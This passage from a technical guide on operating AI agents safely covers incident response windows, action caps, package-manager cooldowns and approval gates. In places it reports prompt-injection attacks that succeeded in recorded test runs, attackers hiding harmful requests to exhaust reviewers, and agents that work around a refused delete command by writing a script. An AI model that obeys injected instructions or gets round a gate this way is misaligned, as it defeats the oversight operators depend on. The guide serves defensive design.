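The operator should plan for a slow response rather than an average one. A common choice is the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of responses finish. With 20 incidents a year, about one response a year would overrun that window. Planning for the 99th percentile would reduce this to about one every five years, which may justify the longer window if an overrun would be disastrous.

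Among the malicious packages that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the median release stayed online for 3.1 hours, but the 95th percentile of the recorded times lies somewhere between one day and 2.5 days.

Few operators have had enough incidents to calculate a percentile, so most will need rehearsals. Staff can plant a harmless mistake, such as a wrong price on a test product, and time the response from start to finish. Some rehearsals should fall at night and at weekends, since the Hugging Face intrusion ran mostly over a weekend. Twenty rehearsals may be too few, because the slowest of 20 independent responses has only a 64% chance of exceeding the true 95th percentile (1 − 0.95^20). Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 responses.

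Rehearsals also reveal which mistakes nobody notices. If staff miss more than 5% of the planted mistakes entirely, the 95th percentile of response time has no finite value, and no window is long enough. The operator then needs better monitoring before it can usefully compare response times with windows.

### Why the stages' percentiles do not add up

Measuring each of the five stages separately and adding their 95th percentiles can give a total that is too high or far too low, as two invented teams show. In both teams, the stages are independent of one another.

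| Team | 95th percentile of each stage | Sum of the five | 95th percentile of the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93 minutes | 7 h 45 min | 6 h 14 min |
| B | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 10 h 40 min |

Each of Team A's five stages takes 60 minutes on average, with times that follow a bell curve and a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The stages seldom all run late in the same incident, so adding together a late time for each one overestimates the response window needed.

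Each of Team B's stages takes ten minutes in 96% of cases and ten hours in the other 4%. The 95th percentile of a stage is therefore only ten minutes. But the chance that at least one of the five stages takes ten hours is:

1 − 0.96^5 ≈ 18%

Almost one response in five includes a ten-hour delay, though such a delay is rare in any single stage. A team that planned for 50 minutes would overrun its window far more often than it expected.

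The best solution is to time whole incidents. If an operator has data only for separate stages, it can get a safe upper limit by adding up a higher percentile for each. For example, if there are five stages, each has a 1% chance of exceeding its 99th percentile. The chance that at least one of them does is at most 5 × 1% = 5%, even if the same holiday delays several stages at once. The sum of the five 99th percentiles is therefore at least as long as the 95th percentile of the total. For Team B, this sum is 50 hours, which is safe but nearly five times as long as necessary.

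### The same rule in cars and chemical plants

Safety engineers have long used a similar condition for machines. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the term "fault tolerant time interval" for the time between a fault and the dangerous event it could cause if no safety mechanism acted. A safety mechanism must detect the fault and react to it within this interval.

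Suppose a fault in a steering motor could push a car out of its lane after 100 milliseconds. If the car tests the motor every 20 milliseconds and needs 50 to switch it off, the worst case is about 70 milliseconds, which is within the limit. The worst case includes the full 20 milliseconds because the fault could occur just after a test. An operator that checks its agent's work once a day should likewise allow a full day for detection, even though the average wait is only half a day.

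In chemical plants and refineries, "process safety time" is the time between a failure and the accident it could cause. A common rule of thumb gives the safety system half of this time and keeps the rest as a margin. If a faulty pump would make a tank overflow after ten minutes, the sensor, controller and valve would together have five minutes to respond. By the same rule, a software agent's operator who needs four hours to respond would want a reversal window of at least eight hours.

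The comparison with agents is imperfect. In a car or a refinery, the response has to finish before the harm happens, whereas an agent's operator usually responds after the harmful action and has to finish before the damage becomes permanent. Engineers can also calculate a valve's closing time much more reliably than an operator can predict when an employee will read an alert.

### How long providers allow

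Reversal windows vary widely between services. The table gives some providers' standard terms as of 2025. Providers change these terms and customers can adjust some of them, so an operator should check the current settings of its own accounts.

| Action | Window | What the user can do | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email with Gmail | 5 to 30 seconds, as the user chooses | Cancel the message before it leaves | Restores the earlier state |
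| Deleting a file from Google Cloud Storage | 7 days by default | Recover the file | Restores the earlier state |
| Deleting an encryption key from Amazon's key service | 7 to 30 days, 30 by default | Cancel the deletion | Restores the earlier state |
| Making a duplicate euro transfer under the SEPA scheme | 10 banking days to request a recall | Ask for the money back through the bank | Compensates, if the recipient's side agrees |
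| Taking a customer's payment through PayPal, including by card | 180 days | Refund the customer | Compensates |

The longest window is about half a million times as long as the longest Gmail delay. An operator that needs four hours to respond could still undo every action except the email. If the operator took 54 days to notice a mistake, as OpenAI may have with the Medicare portal, only the refund would still be available.

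An action can cause harm even when the response window is long. Scheduling an encryption key for deletion immediately stops programs that need the key from working, though the data the key protects remains recoverable. A bank can forward a recall request on time and still recover nothing if the recipient refuses to return the money or has already spent it.

The stages that must fit inside the window also differ. Cancelling a key's deletion is quick and completes the repair, so an operator can notice the problem late in the window and still fix it in time. Recovering millions of deleted files can take days, and the operator should count those days as part of its response time unless it can first extend the retention period.

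### Lengthening the window or shortening the response

Keeping deleted data for longer is often the cheapest improvement. If a company's 95th percentile is ten days, keeping deleted files for 30 days instead of seven solves the problem for those files. But the company pays for the extra storage and keeps sensitive data that it may have promised to erase.

Delaying an action is harder because somebody is usually waiting for the result. A shop can hold an agent's marketing emails for four hours without much loss, but a customer who asks for a password reset needs the email at once. A delay is also useless if nobody reviews the actions while they are held.

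An automatic stop shortens the response by suspending the agent as soon as an alert fires, before people confirm the problem and decide what to do. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests after an alert. An automatic stop could have removed almost all of that delay.

A monitor that can stop agents will sometimes stop them by mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags one action in 1,000. At the average rate in the Hugging Face intrusion, 2.7 actions a minute, a group of agents would take almost 3,900 actions a day, so the monitor would wrongly stop them about four times a day. This may be acceptable if staff can restart the agents within minutes, but staff who see many false alarms may start dismissing alarms without checking them.

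Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. If an agent is stopped after charging a customer but before placing the order, the customer has paid for a product that won't arrive. A better design would let the agent finish or compensate for the current step before stopping, as long as this takes seconds rather than hours.

Automatic stops don't speed up repair, so they can't save a database if its last backup will expire before staff finish restoring it.

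### Capping what an agent can do in the meantime

If the operator can't change either duration enough, it can still limit the damage by restricting how fast the agent acts. The worst case is that every action is harmful from the moment something goes wrong. The number of harmful actions is then the number allowed per hour multiplied by the response time in hours. Keeping this below a tolerable number gives the cap:

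allowed actions per hour = tolerable harmful actions ÷ response time in hours

An agent that takes 2.7 actions a minute can take about 650 actions during a four-hour response. If the operator could tolerate only 20 in that time, it should limit the agent to five an hour.

| Response time | Actions at 2.7 a minute | Cap for 20 tolerable actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14 | 240 an hour |
| 1 hour | 162 | 20 an hour |
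| 4 hours | 648 | 5 an hour |
| 64 hours, from Friday 17:00 to Monday 09:00 | 10,368 | About one every three hours |

The formula can also give the maximum response time. If an agent takes 162 actions an hour and no more than 20 may be harmful, the operator must respond within about seven and a half minutes. An automatic stop can realistically respond that quickly, but most people cannot.

An agent cannot act after it has been stopped, so the response time in this formula does not need to include repair time. Including it makes the cap stricter than necessary.

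A cap of five actions an hour makes more sense if it covers only actions that change something or send information outside. Capping reading and drafting too would keep most agents from doing useful work. Reading still needs a limit if the agent has access to secrets, because someone could use a stolen password to do damage after the agent has stopped.

If the system restarts its count of actions each clock hour, an agent can take five actions at 10:59 and five more at 11:00. A four-hour period can also touch five clock hours, which would allow 25 actions instead of 20. A rule of "no more than 20 in any four hours" enforces the intended limit. Ten agents working for the same operator should share one allowance, because separate allowances would permit 200 harmful actions.

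A cap on the number of actions doesn't work when one action can do unlimited damage. The agent at PocketOS deleted the live database and its nearest backups with a single command, so even a cap of one action an hour would not have helped. In such cases, the operator should cap the amount of damage instead. If a shop can tolerate €2,000 in wrong refunds and needs four hours to respond, its agent may refund up to €500 an hour. A limit on the number of recipients or deleted records works the same way.

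### Package cooldowns as a deliberate window

The best-tested example of a deliberately created response window is the cooldown in package managers, the programs that download and install packages. A package manager with a cooldown doesn't install a newly published version until it has reached a set age. A one-day cooldown protects a user from a malicious version if the registry removes it within a day of publication. To give this protection, the cooldown must be at least as long as the total time from publication to removal, including handling time at PyPI or npm.

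Without a cooldown, update tools can spread malware quickly. GitHub's tool Dependabot watches for new versions and proposes them to a project's developers. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that 56% of the update schedules in Dependabot settings were daily, and that other software automatically merged about 8% of Dependabot's proposals. In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other npm packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the malicious versions were online for roughly two hours. That is a quick response for a registry, but it still leaves plenty of time for an automated update to pick them up.

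Santos-Grueiro calculated that a strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 reconstructed malicious releases, and a seven-day cooldown 40. The longest known time online was 2.5 days, so three days would have worked as well as seven. The remaining release has no known removal time and might have outlasted any of these cooldowns.

Other collections of attacks give somewhat weaker results. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks William Woodruff examined had windows of less than a week. In Santos-Grueiro's npm-wide data, 17% of malicious versions had no security advisory after seven days, although many of them had probably been removed before the advisory appeared. A cooldown of a few days seems to stop most attacks on well-known packages, but there is much less evidence for obscure ones.

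All of these results are calculations from past attacks, not experiments that assigned some projects to wait and others not to. The calculations assume that people would have found the malware just as quickly if more users had been waiting.

### Defaults in pnpm, pip and uv

pnpm is an alternative to npm's own installer, while pip and uv install Python packages. Only pnpm applies a cooldown unless the user turns it off.

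| Tool | Default | How a user changes it |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | One day, with exceptions | Set a number of minutes |
| pip | None | Give a date or a number of days |
| uv | None | Give a date or a duration, such as "1 week" |
| Dependabot | Three days, except for security updates | Set a number of days |

pnpm introduced its default in version 11. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, the default allows a younger version if no version within the requested range is old enough. A project that asks for exactly axios 1.14.1 could therefore have received the malicious release minutes after publication. If the user sets the age explicitly, even to the same 1,440 minutes, pnpm refuses to install the package instead. Santos-Grueiro recommends doing this, and the 36 of 41 figure applies only to the strict version.

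The reason given for the cooldown on the same settings page is that registries usually discover and remove malicious releases within an hour. That is optimistic for attacks on established packages, given the median of 3.1 hours, but a one-day cooldown leaves a large margin either way.

The tools also differ when a registry doesn't record upload times. pnpm skips the age check by default and installs the package, so a company that downloads through a private mirror may have no protection without realising it. According to the documentation from Astral, which develops uv, uv treats such a package as unavailable unless the user exempts it. uv's approach is safer, but it can break an installation that used to work.

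pip users have to choose a cooldown themselves, and the option works only with package indexes that provide upload times, according to PyPA's *pip index*. When Simon Willison, a software developer, tried it with a four-day limit soon after its release, pip installed an older version of his package instead of the one he had just published, according to InfoQ (2026).

Before Dependabot had a default, few projects chose a cooldown. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub projects with working Dependabot settings and found that 135 (about 9%) had adopted one by the end of April 2026. Among the settings with a general delay, 64% used seven days. Other tools probably influenced the choice of seven days more than measured removal times did. Warnings from automatic security checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and one such checker, zizmor, flags any Dependabot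 cooldown shorter than seven days.

Dependabot holds updates back for three days by default. GitHub chose this period to cover most short-lived attacks without delaying updates longer than necessary. The editor VS Code waits only two hours before updating extensions automatically. If malicious extensions stayed online as long as the packages in Santos-Grueiro's data, two hours would be too short to cover most attacks.

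### If everyone waits

Willison (2026) thinks cooldowns may be the best current defence, but points out that they rely on someone else spotting the attack. If every user waited three days, the malware might go unnoticed until they all installed it on the third day.

The main reason to doubt this is that security companies' scanners inspect new versions without waiting for users. In the axios attack, Socket's scanner flagged the malicious dependency before the first poisoned axios version appeared. GitHub expects scanners and researchers to use the three days for such checks.

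Users still contribute, and their reports sped up PyPI's response to the LiteLLM attack. Suppose users had been the only source of reports, and the time to the first report was inversely proportional to the number who installed immediately.

| Share of users who wait | First report after | Quarantine after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| 90% | 13 hours | 14 hours |
| 99% | 5.5 days | 5.5 days |

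A one-day cooldown would still have been long enough if 90% of users had waited, but even three days would have been too short if 99% had. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it leaves out scanners, but it shows that the objection becomes serious only when nearly everyone waits. The attacks in Santos-Grueiro's data can't settle the question because the latest, in March 2026, came before Dependabot's default.

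### Urgent fixes and dormant malware

A cooldown delays security fixes and other good releases along with bad ones. Shigeoka (2025), in *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates*, describes a project whose one-day cooldown blocked an urgent fix. The developers bypassed the cooldown using pnpm's list of exemptions.

If a developer exempts a whole package from the delay, an attacker who later hijacks that package can reach the developer's project immediately. Exempting only the exact version that contains the fix avoids this. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, is testing a design with no exemption list. The developer requests one specific new version, and Cargo records the choice.

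Some tools automatically exempt urgent fixes from the cooldown. Dependabot skips it for security updates and also overrides pnpm's own age limit for them. Hex, a package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the cooldown when the version in use has a known security problem. These exceptions work only after somebody has published a warning about the flaw, so PyPI advises users to combine cooldowns with regular scans for vulnerable packages. For ordinary updates, three days adds little to the weeks that most organisations already take to patch.

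Malware that stays hidden for longer than the cooldown gets through. GitHub acknowledges that its default cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, compromised build systems or sabotage by a project's own maintainers. The package that stole Amazon credentials was on PyPI for more than three and a half years, so no practical cooldown would have kept it out.

An attacker could also program malware to do nothing for its first eight days. Researchers who watch what a package does when it runs would miss the malware during that time, but those who read the code could still find it, and they would have eight more days to do so. Longer cooldowns make this kind of attack harder but don't rule it out.

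A cooldown can fail if it measures the wrong age. For GitHub Actions, the reusable steps in GitHub's automated builds, Dependabot counts from the date of the code change instead of the release date. *Package managers need to cool down* gives the example of code written 100 days ago and released yesterday, which passes a seven-day cooldown even though outsiders may have had only one day to examine it.

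## Which actions should wait for approval

An operator can use a gate when it can neither undo an action in time nor limit the damage with a cap. A gate is software that holds an action until a person or an independent check approves it. Each hold takes time and attention, so the operator has to decide which actions are worth holding.

### A rule for holding an action

The decision depends on five quantities:

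- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong;
- *q*, the chance that the gate catches a wrong action;
- *r*, the chance that the operator reverses a wrong action in time;
- *L*, the loss if nobody reverses it in time;
- *C*, the cost of holding the action.

Without a gate, the expected loss from an action is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. A gate removes the share *q* of that loss but adds the cost *C* to every action, right or wrong. The operator should therefore hold the action when:

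*p* × *q* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose an agent sometimes deletes database tables. One deletion in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong one costs $200,000, the gate catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each hold takes $5 of an employee's time. If the backups are poor and staff could reverse only 10% of mistakes, the gate saves:

0.001 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $200,000 = $144 per deletion

If the database instead keeps deleted tables for 30 days, and staff notice and restore 99% of mistakes within that time, the gate saves:

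0.001 × 0.8 × 0.01 × $200,000 = $1.60 per deletion

The first gate is well worth its $5 and the second is not. The table shows the total expected cost of each deletion.

| Chance of reversal in time | No gate | Gate, including the $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180 | $41 |
| 99% | $2 | $5.40 |

Making deletions recoverable lowers the expected cost much more than the gate does, not counting the cost of the extra storage. Operators should therefore try to lengthen the reversal window first, and use gates mainly for actions where they can't. If the other figures stay the same, the gate is worth having until *r* reaches about 97%.

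The rule uses only the average loss, so a company that one mistake could bankrupt should hold more actions for approval. It treats a timely reversal as free, but counting $500 of staff time for each one would raise the saving in the recoverable case only from $1.60 to about $2. It also assumes that the mistakes the gate catches are as costly and as reversible as those it misses, and that *C* includes the cost of refusing good actions by mistake. It treats *q* as fixed, although tired reviewers catch fewer mistakes.

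Operators will seldom know *p* or *L* precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. With poor backups, the gate in the example would be worth using even if only one deletion in 28,000 were wrong.

### Five classes of reversibility

Estimating *r* separately for hundreds of tools would take a long time. Waghmare and Sufi offer a shortcut by sorting tools into five classes, each with a suggested policy.

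| Class | How to undo the effect | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Act |
| R1, restorable | Restore a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | Take a known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Get help from a person or an outside process, or spend unlimited effort | Ask each time |
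| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Never act without explicit permission |

Their registry applies these classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. It places 333 tools in R0 (no effect) and 115 in R4 (irreversible), so it classes more than half of the 203 tools that have any effect as irreversible. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and the counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool.

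Sufi then rated a sample of 148 tools. Only 75 of the ratings, or 51%, matched the registry, while 67 were higher (harder to undo) and six were lower. For 139 of the tools, Sufi approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the two authors do not present the review as independent confirmation. The overall figure also hides a large difference between classes:

| Registry class | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
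|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The disagreement over R1 is the most serious, because an agent may use R1 tools to change things without asking. The review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools into classes that need approval. Some differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change or who could reverse it, and others from errors in the AI's suggestions. The 51% therefore does not measure the registry's accuracy, but it suggests that the middle classes are hard to apply from a tool's description alone.

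Developers can also attach their own hints to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with the registry for 481 tools. For 61 tools, using the hints instead of the registry would change whether approval was needed. For 20 of those, an agent following the hints could proceed without the approval that the registry would require.

### The cost of a wrong label

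A label that is too lenient costs more than one that is too strict. In the deletion example, holding a recoverable deletion wastes $3.40, while failing to hold an irreversible one gives up $155. The operator should therefore hold a deletion labeled recoverable if the chance that the label is wrong exceeds about 2%.

Automatic labelling falls well short of that standard. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a language model that labels tools from their names and descriptions. In simulated bans on each category of action, the labels missed 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this to 11%. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones is probably lower.

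A recent test restore in the same system is better evidence than a label that an action can be undone. Until staff have done one, treating the tool's actions as irreversible costs a few dollars per action.

### A replay of recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also calculated which actions their system would have held in 2,158 recorded test runs, all by an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. In 949 of the runs, the agent was given material containing planted hostile instructions. These attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those.

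| Rule | Responsible actions held, out of 29 | Approvals per harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Hold only the most severe actions | 9 | 0.90 |
| Hold every action that changes something | 18 | 1.567 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 | 1.575 |

The session guard records whether the agent has read any data. Once it has, the guard holds any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. All 11 additional actions came from treating web page fetches as possible leaks, since the address an agent requests can itself carry data. Counting web fetches as ordinary reading brought the total back to 18.

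Holding an attack stops it only if a reviewer then refuses the action. If reviewers refused 60% of the wrong actions put to them, they would stop about 17 of the 29 attacks. The approvals would also burden legitimate work. Of 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, the guard would have interrupted 651 (85%) at least once.

The replay used old recordings, so nobody approved or refused anything, and the agent could not react to a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi say the replay does not show a reduction in real harm. They also used their own judgement to choose the 29 attributable runs, and a different model might attack or behave differently.

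### Searching for an inverse at run time

*POLAR* checks reversibility at the moment the agent proposes an action. Its developers first write down how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR looks for a complete sequence of steps that would undo it, given the current contents of the database. The sequence is only as good as its weakest step:

score of the sequence = lowest score of any step

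An exact reversal scores close to 1, and an irreversible step scores 0. A partial remedy, such as cancelling a booking for a fee, scores the developers' confidence in it multiplied by the share of value it preserves. With 95% confidence and a 10% loss, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. POLAR refuses any call that scores below 0.80 or has no complete sequence.

The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telephone-company tasks. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Weaker models improved on airline tasks, but stronger models often did worse, and most models did worse on retail tasks.

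| Model | Tasks | Score without a gate | Score with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Airline | 0.291 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Airline | 0.660 | 0.541 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Retail | 0.455 | 0.213 |

In retail, POLAR mostly refused returns, exchanges and cancellations, which have effects outside the shop but may well have been requested by customers. The decision rule helps explain the poor results. POLAR checks only whether an action is reversible. It does not account for the fact that a requested return is unlikely to be wrong and that refusing it does considerable harm. It also refused these actions outright, with no person available to approve them.

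Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for an inverse. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, a version of POLAR with no usable inverses refused nearly every change and still gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better when software stops it from acting. The task score also does not measure harm, and POLAR never runs the inverse to check that it works.

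### Five kinds of action to hold

If *p* is 0.1%, *q* is 0.8 and a hold costs $5, the operator should hold an action when its unrecoverable loss, (1 − *r*) × *L*, is more than $6,250. The table gives examples above and below this threshold for five kinds of action.

| Kind of action | Usually let through | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to outsiders | A delivery date sent to the customer who asked | A customer list sent to a new address |
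| Payment | A $40 refund to the original card | A $60,000 transfer to a new bank account |
| Deletion | A file that stays recoverable for 30 days | A database together with its backups |
| Public release | An upload to a private test server | A new version of a widely used package |
| Access rights and logs | One hour's access to a test folder | Wider permissions for the agent itself, or a log turned off |

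For a disclosure, *r* is close to zero, so the decision depends almost entirely on what the message contains. *Revisable by Design* classifies a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi classify it as irreversible. A correction is a reasonable remedy if the email gave a wrong delivery date, but it doesn't help if the email leaked a customer list.

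A payment can often be recovered, but the operator should not count on it. If the bank recovers half of mistaken transfers, the expected loss from the $60,000 transfer is $30,000 if it is a mistake. A new recipient account also makes an error or fraud more likely, which is another reason to hold the transfer for approval.

Deletion should require approval when it would also erase the backups staff would need for recovery, as happened at PocketOS. Public releases are like disclosures, except that the loss grows with every download.

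Changes to access rights and logs can lead to harm before staff reverse them. This risk is easy to underestimate because reversing the setting takes only seconds. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them wrong, and each mistake costs $10,000 unless staff reverse it in time. If turning off a log lowers the chance of timely reversal from 95% to 50%, the expected loss rises from $500 to $5,000 a day.

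Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated gate for the company's coding agent that covers many of the same actions. Its default rules block mass deletion, sending internal data outside, turning off logs, changing the agent's own permissions and releasing directly to live systems.

### What official guidance recommends

Two institutions give irreversibility as a reason for stronger checks. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, bases the need for checking on an action's stakes, its reversibility and the agent's freedom. It lists financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications as irreversible. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, recommends human approval for irreversible actions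 and gives nearly the same three examples.

Neither list of irreversible actions includes changes to permissions or logs. Following the lists literally would also mean holding every routine email for approval. An agent that sends 500 delivery updates a day would generate 500 approval requests, although hardly any of the messages could cause a serious loss. The lists work better as a guide to which actions need a closer look at *r* and *L*.

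IMDA also gives the example of Dayos, a company that sells automation software, to show how such guidance can be applied. Dayos scored each type of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be and whether a person could realistically review the request. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and is not allowed to handle the other 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

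The company puts password resets and access requests in the automatic group because it considers them fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. That seems too lenient. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, staff can lock the account again, but they cannot take back what the impostor has read. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials in class R3, which requires approval each time.

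### When the answer changes for the same tool

A tool's name is often not enough to decide whether a call should wait for approval, because the call's effect can also depend on its arguments, the details the agent supplies each time. For example, a file editor can overwrite a document unless its preview option is on. In Waghmare and Sufi's review, the AI rated a browser search tool as harmless because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

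An approval gate should let through only commands that match narrowly defined safe forms, and hold everything else for approval. Searching for dangerous words is less reliable because a harmful command may not contain any. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data.

Whether an action should wait for approval can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that a series of individually permitted actions can add up to a leak. Suppose an agent may read customer files and post in a chat shared with suppliers. A post at 09:00 needs no approval if the agent has read nothing confidential. After the agent opens a customer file at 09:30, the gate should hold any new post to that chat, because it might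 contain the file's contents.

Many small losses can add up to a large one. If the operator can recover half of all wrong refunds, a wrong $40 refund loses $20 on average, far below the $6,250 threshold. But if an agent misunderstands something and wrongly refunds 1,000 customers $40 each, the expected loss is $20,000. The gate should hold the whole batch for a single approval, and it should add up refunds over time so that the agent cannot avoid the threshold by sending them one by one.

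Individually reversible actions can become irreversible in large numbers. If one altered record takes ten minutes to correct, 5,000 take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks for one person. If the backup with the correct values expires after 30 days, that person will lose the ability to correct most of the records. An operator can find the safe number by dividing the staff hours available before the backup expires by the time one repair takes. One employee with 160 hours could repair 960 records, so larger batches should wait for approval.

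### How many actions this would hold

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available figure for how often agents take irreversible actions. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

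At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would make about eight irreversible ones, few enough for a person to review carefully. The session guard in Waghmare and Sufi's replay held far more for approval, about 217 of every 1,000 calls in harmless runs. That guard also covers compensable actions, and the recorded tasks were mostly customer service, where agents often change bookings and orders, whereas nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's data concerned software development.

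The 0.8% figure is uncertain because Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls and could not always distinguish tests from real use. It also classified each call separately, so it would have missed harm that builds up over several calls. The figure would be much higher for an agent that pays invoices all day.

The study also found that users require approval less often as they gain experience. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

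Anthropic sells these agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its conclusion agrees with the decision rule for reversible actions. An attentive user can stop a bad edit and restore the file but cannot take back a sent email, so the argument does not extend to the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible.

### People who approve by habit

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of requests if only one action in 1,000 were wrong. IMDA suggests tracking how often people refuse requests and how quickly they answer, but a low refusal rate can mean either a careless reviewer or a reliable agent. Planting a few wrong requests and counting how many the reviewer refuses measures *q* directly.

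In a similar user study, Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided whether to approve each action individually. Others first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action. The table shows how often participants in each group approved an unrequested action when the assistant asked.

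| Unrequested action | Approval for every action | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 67% |

People who reviewed every action therefore had a *q* of about 0.6. With that value, the threshold for holding an action rises from $6,250 to about $8,300, so a weaker reviewer is worth using on fewer actions. At work, *q* could be even lower, because a reviewer who sees one bad action in 1,000 has little reason to stay alert, whereas more than a third of the actions in the study were unrequested. It could also be higher, because participants had no real money or data at stake.

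The participants who wrote rules saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, yet they approved more of the bad ones. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most decisions. Those who most disliked an action may have chosen "never" and so received no request, leaving more willing people among those asked. This can explain only part of the difference, because at least 43% of everyone in the rules group let the public post through. Yan also recruited some of that group later, without random assignment.

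Evidence suggests that too many approval requests make people careless. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

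*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to argue that more approval requests can produce a worse result. In an invented example, one gate sends a reviewer the 20 riskiest actions each day, which include 70% of the mistakes. The reviewer catches 80% of those, or 56% of all mistakes. Another gate sends 300 actions, which include all the mistakes, but the tired reviewer catches only 30%. The paper's results come from modelling, so the point at which real reviewers tire is still unknown.

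Attackers could exploit this tiredness by hiding one harmful request among hundreds of harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect such attacks. It also describes agent platforms that let people edit a proposed action or review a whole plan, instead of only accepting or rejecting each step.

Clearer approval requests should also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user could recover from the action. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's examples, explains complex commands in plain language and mentions their side effects. A reviewer is more likely to judge an action correctly if the request reads "delete 4,812 customer records, no backup" than if it shows only the command.

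### Automated checks before the human one

A gate can use a language model instead of a person for some decisions. In Anthropic's automatic mode, the model compares each risky action with what the user asked for. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

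Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. At these rates, the check would flag 83 of the wrong actions and about 400 good ones, so a person could review 483 actions instead of 100,000. People who approved every action in Yan's study took roughly eight seconds per action. At that pace, the review would take about an hour instead of more than 200.

An automated check can also be worth using where a human one is not. If it costs ten cents per action, it is worthwhile even for the recoverable deletion, where catching 83% of mistakes saves $1.66. For the deletion with poor backups, the 17% of mistakes it misses are still too expensive. Anthropic likewise advises against replacing careful human review of important systems with its automatic mode.

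The maker of the code editor Cursor reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted. These figures show that automated checks can work while rarely interrupting users, but they don't measure how many harmful actions the checks miss.

After a refusal, agents often look for another way to finish the task. An agent that is refused permission to run a delete command might write a script that does the same thing. The gate therefore has to judge an action by its effect rather than its wording. Anthropic's system also stops the agent and calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

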